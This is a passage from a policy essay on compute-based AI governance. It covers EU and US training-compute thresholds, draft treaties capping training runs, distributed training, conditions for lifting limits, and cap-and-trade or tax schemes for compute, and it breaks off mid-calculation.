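The experts thought the risks were large. If companies and governments carried on as before, they put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18% for the concentration of power and 17% for competition between developers. With cost-effective precautions, the figures fell to 11% and 7%. However, "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers who each lost a year's salary of $100,000 would be enough:

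1,000,000 × $100,000 = $100 billion

That could happen even in a future that goes well, so these percentages are weak evidence about existential risk. They may also be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks are probably more worried than most.

### One very capable model

None of these accounts is mainly about compute, so whether a compute cap would help depends on how more compute could lead to harm. One possibility is that a company uses a very large training run to produce a model with a dangerous new ability. The risk then depends on the largest run, not on everyone's combined compute.

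Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers were still improving models by training larger ones. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. Trout and colleagues use Mythos Preview to show that one release can change the risks for everyone, even if the model works as intended.

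This doesn't show that the size of the training run gave Mythos its abilities. Bengio and colleagues write that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more compute to work out each answer. A limit on the largest run could therefore miss some of the danger.

A cap on aggregate compute would be a very blunt way to prevent a large run. Suppose all 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 could have worked together at half their top speed. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4's training would then have taken:

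20.2 × 10⁶ × 5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10²² FLOP per second

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 10²² = 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours

The run would still have taken less than two months with only a hundredth of the chips. To prevent such a run, governments would have to cut total compute enormously or stop any one company from using much of it.

### Faster research for everyone

Companies also use compute to test new ideas, and most of these tests need far less of it than a full training run. Bengio and colleagues thought AI progress could accelerate dramatically by 2030 if AI systems began to speed up AI research. More compute would then allow more experiments and more AI systems to run them.

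Whether total research compute matters depends on how freely results spread. Suppose ten laboratories each run 100 experiments a month and publish everything, so that all of them learn from 1,000 experiments. If one laboratory halves its research, they all still learn from 950, so cutting back alone achieves little. If all ten halve their research, the number falls to 500. But if they keep their results secret, each learns only from its own 100, and a laboratory that cuts back slows only itself. The pace at the frontier would then depend mostly on the laboratory with the most research compute. In practice, companies publish some results and keep others secret, so the total and its distribution both matter, much more than the size of the largest single run.

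Evidence suggests that AI is progressing quickly, but it is hard to say how much of this progress comes from research compute. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. Techniques used after initial training are also becoming more important, which suggests that companies can make progress without ever larger initial training runs. Neither finding separates the effect of compute from that of better ideas or more researchers.

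### More copies at work

Gradual disempowerment depends most directly on how many AI systems are at work. A human expert needs years of training, but as Kulveit and colleagues point out, a company can copy an AI system for the price of the compute. The largest training run affects which jobs the copies can do, while the total compute available to run them limits their number. Kulveit and colleagues also think humanity could lose its influence without any single great advance in AI, so limiting the largest training run might not prevent that loss.

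AI use is growing. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, and that millions of AI agents were already interacting with one another. These numbers measure use, but people can use AI a great deal without losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring that loss by tracking, for example, AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems mostly make.

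Even under a strict cap on chips, the number of AI copies could grow. Suppose one H100-equivalent can run one AI office worker. The 2025 stock of chips could run about 20 million of them, if it did nothing else. If engineers made the same model run on a tenth of the computing power, the same chips could run 200 million. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap as efficiency improved to hold the number steady.

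### Could people reverse the change?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their work or freedom tend to organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Countries also differ, and Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb job losses. Events could therefore take different paths or reverse, though he expects serious conflict along the way.

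The criticism isn't entirely fair to Kasirzadeh, who describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. The Luddites are also a weak example of reversal, since Jedlička himself says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. More importantly, strikes and mutinies work because someone needs the people who take part. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance will be most effective early, before most people have felt much harm.

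So far, companies have been able to undo problems quickly. OpenAI took a week to reverse its GPT-4o update, and Trout and colleagues note that strange behaviour among interacting agents has not lasted long. It would be much harder to bring back a profession. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that AI seems likely to take over, and a country that stopped training translators for twenty years could not replace them quickly.

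### Culprits and other remedies

It may be possible to identify who is responsible for a harm even when many contributed to it. Three companies supply most of the models, and the German judges in the RWE case were willing in principle to make a company pay for its share of a harm with far more contributors. It is harder to say what each AI company did wrong. One participant in the Delphi study argued that chatbot makers shouldn't have to protect call-centre workers, because the call centres decide whether to replace or retrain them. A call centre can reply that it would lose its customers if it kept its staff. Under both arguments, protecting the workers is left to the government, which may not have made any decision about it.

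The problem may be one of policy rather than compute. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) links managing a gradual loss of control largely to how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. Saeri and colleagues likewise treat the concentration of power as a matter for competition policy and labour protection. Kulveit and colleagues propose human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. None of these measures requires counting chips. Two countries with the same amount of compute could have very different outcomes if one used it to help its officials and the other used it to replace them.

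Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that adopt such rules may fall behind those that don't. A compute cap would face the same pressures. Its main advantage is that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell whether a manager or an AI system really made a decision. A cap might therefore give governments more time to pass other laws, but it wouldn't determine who benefits from the AI companies could still run.

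## Limits on the size of a single training run

The European Union and some American states impose duties on developers of AI models whose training compute reaches a set number of FLOP, called a training-compute threshold, but neither the EU nor the United States caps the size of a training run. Two draft treaties would set a compute cap on each run and make any larger run illegal.

### Europe's presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

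The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and offers it in the EU, must document how it works, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

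The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable in existence and therefore poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large runs well in advance, so the notice may be due before training starts.

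The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the compute figure suggests. It can't rely on the model's safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same class if the model is capable enough. The threshold therefore assigns the burden of proof without settling whether a particular model is dangerous.

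Providers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In late August it asked companies about their safety measures, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Such a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

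### What counts towards the total

A provider should generally count all the computation that contributes to its model's abilities. If it generates 100 artificial examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the work of generating all 100, unless the examples are publicly available. It doesn't have to count safety tests or failed experiments whose results it throws away. It also doesn't have to count the training of a larger model whose answers the new model learns to imitate, so the official figure can greatly understate the computation behind the new model's abilities.

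To estimate the total, a provider can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days at half speed:

10,000 × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company would cross the threshold on about the 23rd day. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so the true figure could be as low as 0.9 × 10²⁵, which is under the threshold. This uncertainty is tolerable because the threshold only triggers duties that a provider can contest. It would be harder to accept if training runs above the threshold were crimes.

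### Training someone else's model further

Many companies train an existing model further for their own purposes. The Commission generally treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the further training uses more than a third of the original training compute. A bank that uses 1% of the original compute to train a model on its own documents is still a customer.

The reason for using a fraction becomes clearer from the other formula that the Commission suggests for language models. It estimates training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A company that trains the same model on d further tokens uses 6 × P × d. It therefore crosses the line when:

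6 × P × d > ⅓ × 6 × P × D, or d > D/3

A company that modifies an existing model becomes a provider when it trains the model on more than a third as much text as the original developer did, regardless of the model's size. A fixed FLOP threshold would have covered small changes to large models and missed thorough changes to small ones.

The rule can also miss changes that add up. Suppose three companies modify a model one after another, and each adds 30% to the compute of the version it received. None of them has added a third, but the model now has 1.3³, or about 2.2 times, the original compute. The Commission could still intervene if someone noticed the whole chain of changes, because the one-third rule is only an indication and the underlying test is whether a change significantly affects what the model can do or the risk it poses.

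### The American laws at 10²⁶ FLOP

American lawmakers have preferred a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to one of 10²⁵. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) traces the higher threshold to an order by President Biden that required developers to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor had vetoed a bill with the same threshold in 2024.

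California then passed a milder law, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

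Because of the revenue test, two companies with equally large models can have different duties. This makes sense if the aim is to spare young companies paperwork, but lower revenue doesn't make a company's model safer. The EU has no revenue test for systemic risk. None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size, so a company may train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP if it meets the other requirements.

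### Two treaties that would ban large runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty under which governments would regulate AI systems above 10²¹ FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with the same upper limit, but monitoring would start at 10²² FLOP.

The two bans set the same limit but prohibit different things. Miotti would prohibit people from developing, possessing or using a system above the limit. According to Scher and colleagues, there were between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. Miotti's wording would make it illegal to keep one on a home computer. Scher and colleagues would ban only new training runs above the limit and let people keep using existing models. But they would cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP, because a developer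 could otherwise improve a very capable model without exceeding the main limit.

The agreement would also control computing hardware. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents, move it to a declared facility if it isn't already in one, and register its location and the type and number of its chips. They would update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

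For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would hand over its code and give inspectors access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. A parallel draft on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is easier on developers, because a run is approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, although the authority can extend the deadline. This could matter a great deal to a university laboratory that would otherwise wait for two rival governments to agree on its project.

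It helps to translate these numbers into money. At half speed, one H100 performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If renting it costs $2 an hour, the thresholds correspond roughly to these bills:

| Training compute | Rental cost | What happens above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | $1,100 | Regulation (Miotti) |
| 10²² FLOP | $11,000 | Approval and monitoring (Scher and colleagues) |
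| 10²³ FLOP | $110,000 | General-purpose duties (EU); ban on further training of old models (Scher and colleagues) |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.1 million | Ban on new runs (both treaties) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $11 million | Presumption of systemic risk (EU) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $110 million | State duties (California and New York) |

The American laws apply to companies that can spend about $100 million on one run. Miotti's lower threshold could apply to a student whose supervisor pays for the compute. Even the EU's lowest threshold covers many developers. When the Commission published its guidelines in 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

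Scholefield and colleagues describe another draft, by Tolga Bilge, that would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The campaign group PauseAI suggests regulating models from 10²⁵ FLOP. Proposals for where regulation should begin differ by a factor of 10,000, mostly because nobody knows the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

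### Why the limits lie below runs that did no harm

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed limit of 10²⁴. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit. Neither run caused a catastrophe, which raises the question of why a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP should be banned.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit low. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they think a limit that is too high could lead to everyone's death, whereas one that is too low would mean missing out on some useful AI. They also want to stop early because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control every computer that could run it as well as the training of new models. And developers keep learning to do more with less compute, so the limit needs a safety margin.

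Arms-control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But those governments knew what a battleship could do, and each gave up ships in return for similar cuts by its rivals. The AI limit depends much more on a guess about systems that don't exist yet.

A developer with an ordinary project could fairly object to a limit on run size. A hospital network, for example, might want to use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model for its doctors. If the danger comes from the single most powerful model, this run adds nothing to it, because far larger models already exist. Filburn's wheat, by contrast, did add to the surplus that Congress wanted to reduce.

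The ban on large training runs is easier to defend as a rule like a speed limit. Inspectors can measure FLOP more easily than danger, just as police can measure speed more easily than careful driving. A hospital whose own run would have been safe therefore has a reason to obey the rule once it exists, but it also has a claim to fair treatment. Scher and colleagues partly meet that claim by allowing exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses that officials consider safe. However, these exceptions require inspectors to judge what a model is for, which the FLOP limit was meant to make unnecessary.

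The hospital's run might also contribute to a shared danger indirectly. If its engineers discovered a better training method and published it, everybody else could build a more capable model with the same compute. The size of the run is a poor measure of this contribution.

### A limit that loosens by itself

Such discoveries are the main technical problem for any limit in FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. What takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then need:

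- 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year;
- 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years;
- 10²² FLOP after a little over four years, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100.

Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, then in four years the owner of an unregistered cluster could do in a week what takes the largest permitted run today. The threefold rate describes past progress and may be too low for the coming years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the same change would take two years.

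A single idea can also use up much of the safety margin at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Governments could lower the limit as methods improve. Miotti proposes that they review it at least once a year. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a limit reviewed annually would be three times too high just before each review. Reviewing it every two months would reduce the error to about 20%, since 3^(1/6) ≈ 1.2. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest using capability tests to set the new limit. If a model trained with only 4 × 10²³ FLOP reached a score that used to require 10²⁴, governments could lower the limit to match.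 But officials would learn of the improvement only after somebody had used it, so this method also needs a safety margin.

Eventually the limit would have to fall to what ordinary home computers can do. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to do so. They therefore want to restrict research into better AI methods as well, checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. It also raises the problem of small contributions again, because most papers lower the compute requirement only slightly, and a researcher who withholds one may expect somebody else to publish the same improvement soon.

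In Europe, the pressure has been in the other direction. Bertuzzi reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise the 10²⁵ threshold to spare local companies. Bertuzzi reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were about to pass the threshold in April 2026, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

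Technical progress can be a reason to raise a compute threshold or to lower it, depending on the threshold's purpose. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, so it should rise as companies train larger ones. A ban is meant to keep all developers below a fixed level of danger, so its limit should fall as better methods let them reach that level with less compute.

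### Computation after training

A model can also become more useful after its training ends, if its owner lets it spend more computation on each answer. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in one attempt out of a hundred, and a computer can check whether a solution works. With 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The training compute is the same as before, but the owner now has a system that nearly always solves the problem. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that if developers came to rely on computation of this kind, it could derail regulation based on training thresholds. The AI company Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) had already argued, correctly, that more training compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk, though Cohere has an interest in lighter rules.

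Two facts make the problem less severe. First, each solution in the example takes 300 times as much compute as one attempt, so only people with many chips can use the extra ability widely. That is a reason to consider limits on total compute as well. Second, the EU's method of counting generally includes the compute a company uses when it runs a model at length to produce training material for its next model, if that material isn't public. A training threshold therefore mainly misses the work a finished model does for its users.

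### A reason to look closer, or a reason to refuse

Given these weaknesses, many supporters of thresholds have always wanted them used to identify models for closer review, not to determine what people may build. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler described a threshold in 2024 as an "initial filter" for finding models that deserve attention. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also recommends using one to trigger further scrutiny. On this view, officials should look at what a large model can do before they restrict it.

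A compute threshold can be less precise when it triggers tests than when it triggers a ban, because if it wrongly catches a harmless model, the developer only pays for some tests, whereas a ban means nobody gets the model. Missing a dangerous model is bad in both cases, but lowering the threshold to miss fewer of them does less harm when it only triggers tests.

However, a filter is only as useful as the examination that follows. Scholefield and colleagues call the testing of AI models an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly alter a model's score, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. The British government's AI testing institute said that tests couldn't certify a system as safe. A model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that scores well may still be unable to help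 an amateur make a weapon.

When tests are this uncertain, their effect depends on who has the burden of proof. Poor tests will let most models through if regulators must show that a model is dangerous, but will stop most of them if developers must show that it is safe, which makes a filter nearly as strict as a ban. Scholefield and colleagues propose a middle course in which auditors examine every model above a threshold and can halt development if they find the risk unacceptable.

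Inspectors can fully test a model only once it exists. Scher and colleagues think that is too late if the model is dangerous, because governments would then have to control its use as well. For medium-sized runs, their agreement lets inspectors examine the model during training and order a pause. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP because they don't trust any test enough at that scale. Someone who thinks a dangerous model would show warning signs during training has much less reason to accept the ban. Some developers will also look for ways around any numerical limit, whether it triggers a test or a ban.

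### One run on many owners' machines

The law usually assumes that one company trains one model, but people can also train a model together. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on chips from about thirty contributors on three continents. The model learned from about a trillion tokens, so the Commission's formula gives:

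6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

That is six times the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval, but the average contributor supplied only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below it.

A larger group makes the contributions smaller still. Suppose volunteers want to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and each owns a gaming computer that performs 10¹³ useful operations a second:

10²⁴ ÷ (10¹³ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 11,600 computers

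If one volunteer withdraws, the others finish about twelve minutes later, or on time if someone replaces her. This is almost exactly like Parfit's cases of the torturers and the people who each contribute a pint of water, except that the volunteers produce a single thing, and nobody can say which part of it came from whom.

Both treaties apply their limits to the whole run, so splitting it among owners doesn't make it smaller. Because Scher and colleagues count networked chips as one cluster, a computer that is legal by itself can become part of a cluster that has to be in a monitored facility. Moving 11,600 gaming computers to such a facility is unrealistic, so the volunteers would in practice have to stop.

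When a group has a model developed by several people or organisations and puts it on the market, the European Commission says that the provider is usually the group's coordinator, but in some cases the group itself. Choosing the coordinator seems sensible, because the coordinator chooses the data, knows the total compute and can end the run, while a volunteer knows only what her own machine has done. The coordinator therefore can't use the no-difference argument.

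This lets the law avoid deciding whether each volunteer acts wrongly, but the question remains. A volunteer who knows that the project will break an agreed limit has joined a shared plan, like one of the torturers, and on Kutz's view she shares authorship of the result even if her computer saves the others only twelve minutes. Someone who rents out spare capacity through an online marketplace and can't see what the customers compute is more like an ordinary driver. It would be reasonable to expect the marketplace to know more about its customers than each owner does.

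The hardest case is a group without a coordinator. A program could distribute the work automatically among anonymous computer owners who never meet or vote. Calling the group the provider would achieve little, because it would have no one to answer EU regulators and no money to pay a fine. Collins would say that such a group isn't organised enough to have duties. Regulators would have to turn to whoever wrote the program, whoever offers the finished model, or the individual owners. Of these, only the owners certainly took part in the training.

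### When to lift a limit

Supporters of a ban mostly describe it as temporary. Miotti would let an international agency lift it once the agency had compelling evidence that it could safely build AI at least as capable as humans. As conditions for lifting a ban, Scher and colleagues mention a research field with years of success at making AI systems do what people intend, agreement among experts that the methods work, protection against misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Reasonable governments could disagree for years about whether any of these conditions had been met.

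Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the question in more detail. He assumes a compute cap on each run, signed by the members of NATO and by China, and looks for conditions under which they should raise it. A good condition would track the real risk, be easy to check, leave governments some freedom and have worked in earlier treaties. His grades for seven options are:

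| Condition | Tracks the risk | Easy to check | Leaves freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for lifting the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
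| Conditions to be agreed later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Of the options for deciding when to end the limit, the one that tracks the risk best is harder to check than most of the others. Counting incidents is easy, but a year with few incidents among small models is little evidence of what larger ones would do. Somebody who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose. A panel of experts could judge progress in safety, but governments might weigh unemployment or military risks differently and refuse to be bound by the panel's judgment. Earlier treaties offer little help, since none of those Finke surveys includes a condition for ending the treaty because it has achieved its purpose.

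Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If governments can't agree on them, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government could also leave on four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about that long.

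Finke and Scher and colleagues disagree mainly about what should happen if governments can't agree. Scher and colleagues would keep their limit in place until the United States and China both consented to change it, which they think could take decades. A government that benefits from the limit could therefore block its removal long after AI had become safe. Finke's limit would lapse in the fifth year without an agreement, so a government that expected to win a renewed race could refuse every proposal and wait. Which risk is worse depends on how likely it is that ending the limit early would lead to disaster, and the governments would disagree about that too.

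How a limit ends also matters. If methods keep improving threefold a year while the limit holds, five years will multiply the effect of a given amount of compute by 3⁵, or 243. Just after the limit ended, a run the size of Grok 4's would then be equivalent to a run 243 times as large using the old methods, and developers might also own more chips. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this potential an overhang and asks whether a developer that resumes larger runs would catch up quickly or only return to its old rate of progress. If it would catch up quickly, ending the limit suddenly could produce a larger jump in ability than anyone has yet had to manage. Finke would raise the limit in steps, which would let inspectors examine each generation of models before allowing the next.

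## Permits for total compute, modelled on carbon markets

A limit on the size of each training run doesn't restrict how many runs a company carries out, or how many copies of a finished model it uses. To limit the total, a government has to divide it among companies. Many governments do this for greenhouse gases through cap-and-trade. The government decides how many tonnes companies may emit in a year and issues that many permits, and each company must hand in one permit for every tonne it emits. Companies may trade permits, so if one can avoid a tonne of emissions for €20 and another only for €80, the first can cut its emissions by a tonne and sell the spare permit to the second for €50, which leaves each €30 better off.

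In such a market, the no-difference argument is largely true of voluntary restraint. If a company uses less compute, somebody else will use the permits it saves unless it refuses to sell them. The Dutch government described this waterbed effect in the Urgenda case. To reduce total compute reliably, a government has to issue fewer permits.

Three proposals from 2026 would apply cap-and-trade to AI, but they would cap quite different things.

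### Permits for high-stakes training runs

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes permits for the compute used in high-stakes training runs. A regulator would decide which runs count as high-stakes, mainly by their size, and cap the compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute if independent evaluators found their safeguards strong, and more if they didn't. Christoph calls this adjustment a risk multiplier.

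Suppose a regulator issues 100 permits, each covering 10²⁵ FLOP at a multiplier of 1, and gives 50 each to two companies, Alder and Birch. Alder has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, while Birch has weaker safeguards and a multiplier of 1.25. Another 10²⁵ FLOP would earn Alder $4 million and Birch $12 million after chip costs. A permit is therefore worth $4 million ÷ 0.8 = $5 million to Alder and $12 million ÷ 1.25 = $9.6 million to Birch. Birch agrees to buy ten permits from Alder at $7 million each.

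| | Multiplier | Permits before | Compute before (10²⁵ FLOP) | Permits after | Compute after (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.8 | 50 | 62.5 | 40 | 50 |
| Birch | 1.25 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 48 |
| Total | | 100 | 102.5 | 100 | 98 |

Alder receives $70 million for compute that would have earned it $50 million, and Birch pays $70 million for compute that earns it $96 million. Birch also has a reason to become safer, because with a multiplier of 1 it would need 48 permits instead of 60 for the same work, saving $84 million at the market price.

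However, these permits don't fix the total amount of compute. The trade reduced the total from 102.5 to 98 units. If both companies earned a multiplier of 0.5, the same 100 permits would cover 200 units, which is reasonable if safer developers do half as much harm per unit. A regulator who wanted to cap compute would have to issue fewer permits as the multipliers fell.

The multiplier is also hard to measure. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) suggests a similar score for deciding how much testing and isolation a model needs, rather than for issuing permits. The score is the model's training compute multiplied by its autonomy (how independently it can act) and its reach (how many people and systems it can affect), each rated from 0 to 1. A model with 50 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1 scores 4. If its owner later connects it to many more systems, raising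 its reach to 0.9, the score becomes 36. A developer needs its permits before training, when nobody can be sure how the developer will use the model.

Christoph expects problems of this kind. He also warns that developers might split their work into runs too small to need permits, and that governments might misuse the monitoring. He argues that imperfect prices still work better than none. Europe issued too many carbon permits after 2005 and the price crashed, but regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. The permits don't account for the whole fall, because governments were also subsidising wind and solar power. But the European record shows that a badly designed market can be repaired if the harm builds up slowly enough to leave time.

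### Allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, have a different aim. They want AI companies to waste less electricity, and they want small companies to be able to compete with large ones. Their allowances would apply only to inference. By their estimates, OpenAI answers 2.5 billion prompts a day at about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each:

2.5 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day

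Each day, that is twice the compute used by the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would permit. Training would need no allowances, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on it would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research".

Governments would give the allowances away, since companies might move abroad if they had to buy them. Each company's allocation would be the amount of computation it did multiplied by a benchmark for the energy each FLOP should take. Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computation and the benchmark is one unit of energy per unit of computation, so each receives 100 allowances. The more efficient company uses 80 units of energy and sells its 20 spare allowances to the other, which uses 120.

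This rewards efficiency, but it doesn't limit the total. If both companies doubled their computation, they would eventually receive twice as many allowances. Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company would use less compute under their system, but they assume that its number of allowances is fixed. They also expect the benchmark to fall each year and bring total FLOP down with it. But if companies become more efficient as fast as the benchmark falls, they can do the same amount of computation with fewer allowances. The proposal is therefore better suited to reducing electricity bills than to preventing a dangerous training run or the growth of AI's influence.

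### Plan A's limit on growth

The third proposal is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The team puts the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

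Under a plan quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), participating countries would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the number of robots and the amount of compute they produce. Permits to build either would go to the highest bidder, who could resell them, and the government would pay out the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The paper points out that this amounts to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, except that companies pay before they build, which makes evasion harder.

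The cap would be very loose by today's standards. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in production and an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. That cap is about 250 times the world's total at the end of 2025. Growth would then slow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes annual growth in the stock of compute of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about 26% to 100%, from 2034 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox also mention a limit of one doubling a year, but they seem to mean the size of the economy.

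Plan A can allow so much hardware because it relies on other rules to keep AI from becoming too capable, including a near-total pause once AI matches top human experts. Its permits mainly slow the economic upheaval and share out the proceeds. They depend on an agreement about each country's share, which the LessWrong review predicts will be the hardest part to negotiate because no obvious rule would satisfy both China and the United States.

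### A cap or a tax

A government could also tax compute and let companies use as much as they were willing to pay for. If it knew exactly what compute was worth to them, it could reach any total it wanted with either a tax or a cap, but in practice it has to guess. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the better choice then depends on whether the harm done by one more unit changes faster, as the total rises, than the cost to companies of giving one up.

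Suppose a government must choose between taxing compute at $20 a unit and capping it at 100 units. Under the tax, companies will use 90 units if demand is low and 110 if it is high. Under the cap, they will use 100 either way.

If every unit does $20 of harm, the $20 tax is exactly right, because companies will use a unit only when it is worth more to them than the harm it does. The cap allows ten units too many when demand is low and ten too few when it is high. If each further unit is worth $1 less to companies than the one before, the gap between a unit's value and its harm averages $5 across those ten units, so either mistake costs 10 × $5 = $50.

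But suppose using more than 105 units also causes a disaster that costs $1,000. The tax now leads to disaster whenever demand is high. If high and low demand are equally likely, the expected harm is $500, which is ten times the loss under the cap. This is why a possible catastrophe seems to favour a cap.

The argument works only if the government knows roughly where the danger begins. Suppose instead that a disaster would cost $20,000 and could begin at any point between 0 and 1,000 units, all equally likely. Each extra unit then adds a chance of 1 in 1,000:

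1/1,000 × $20,000 = $20

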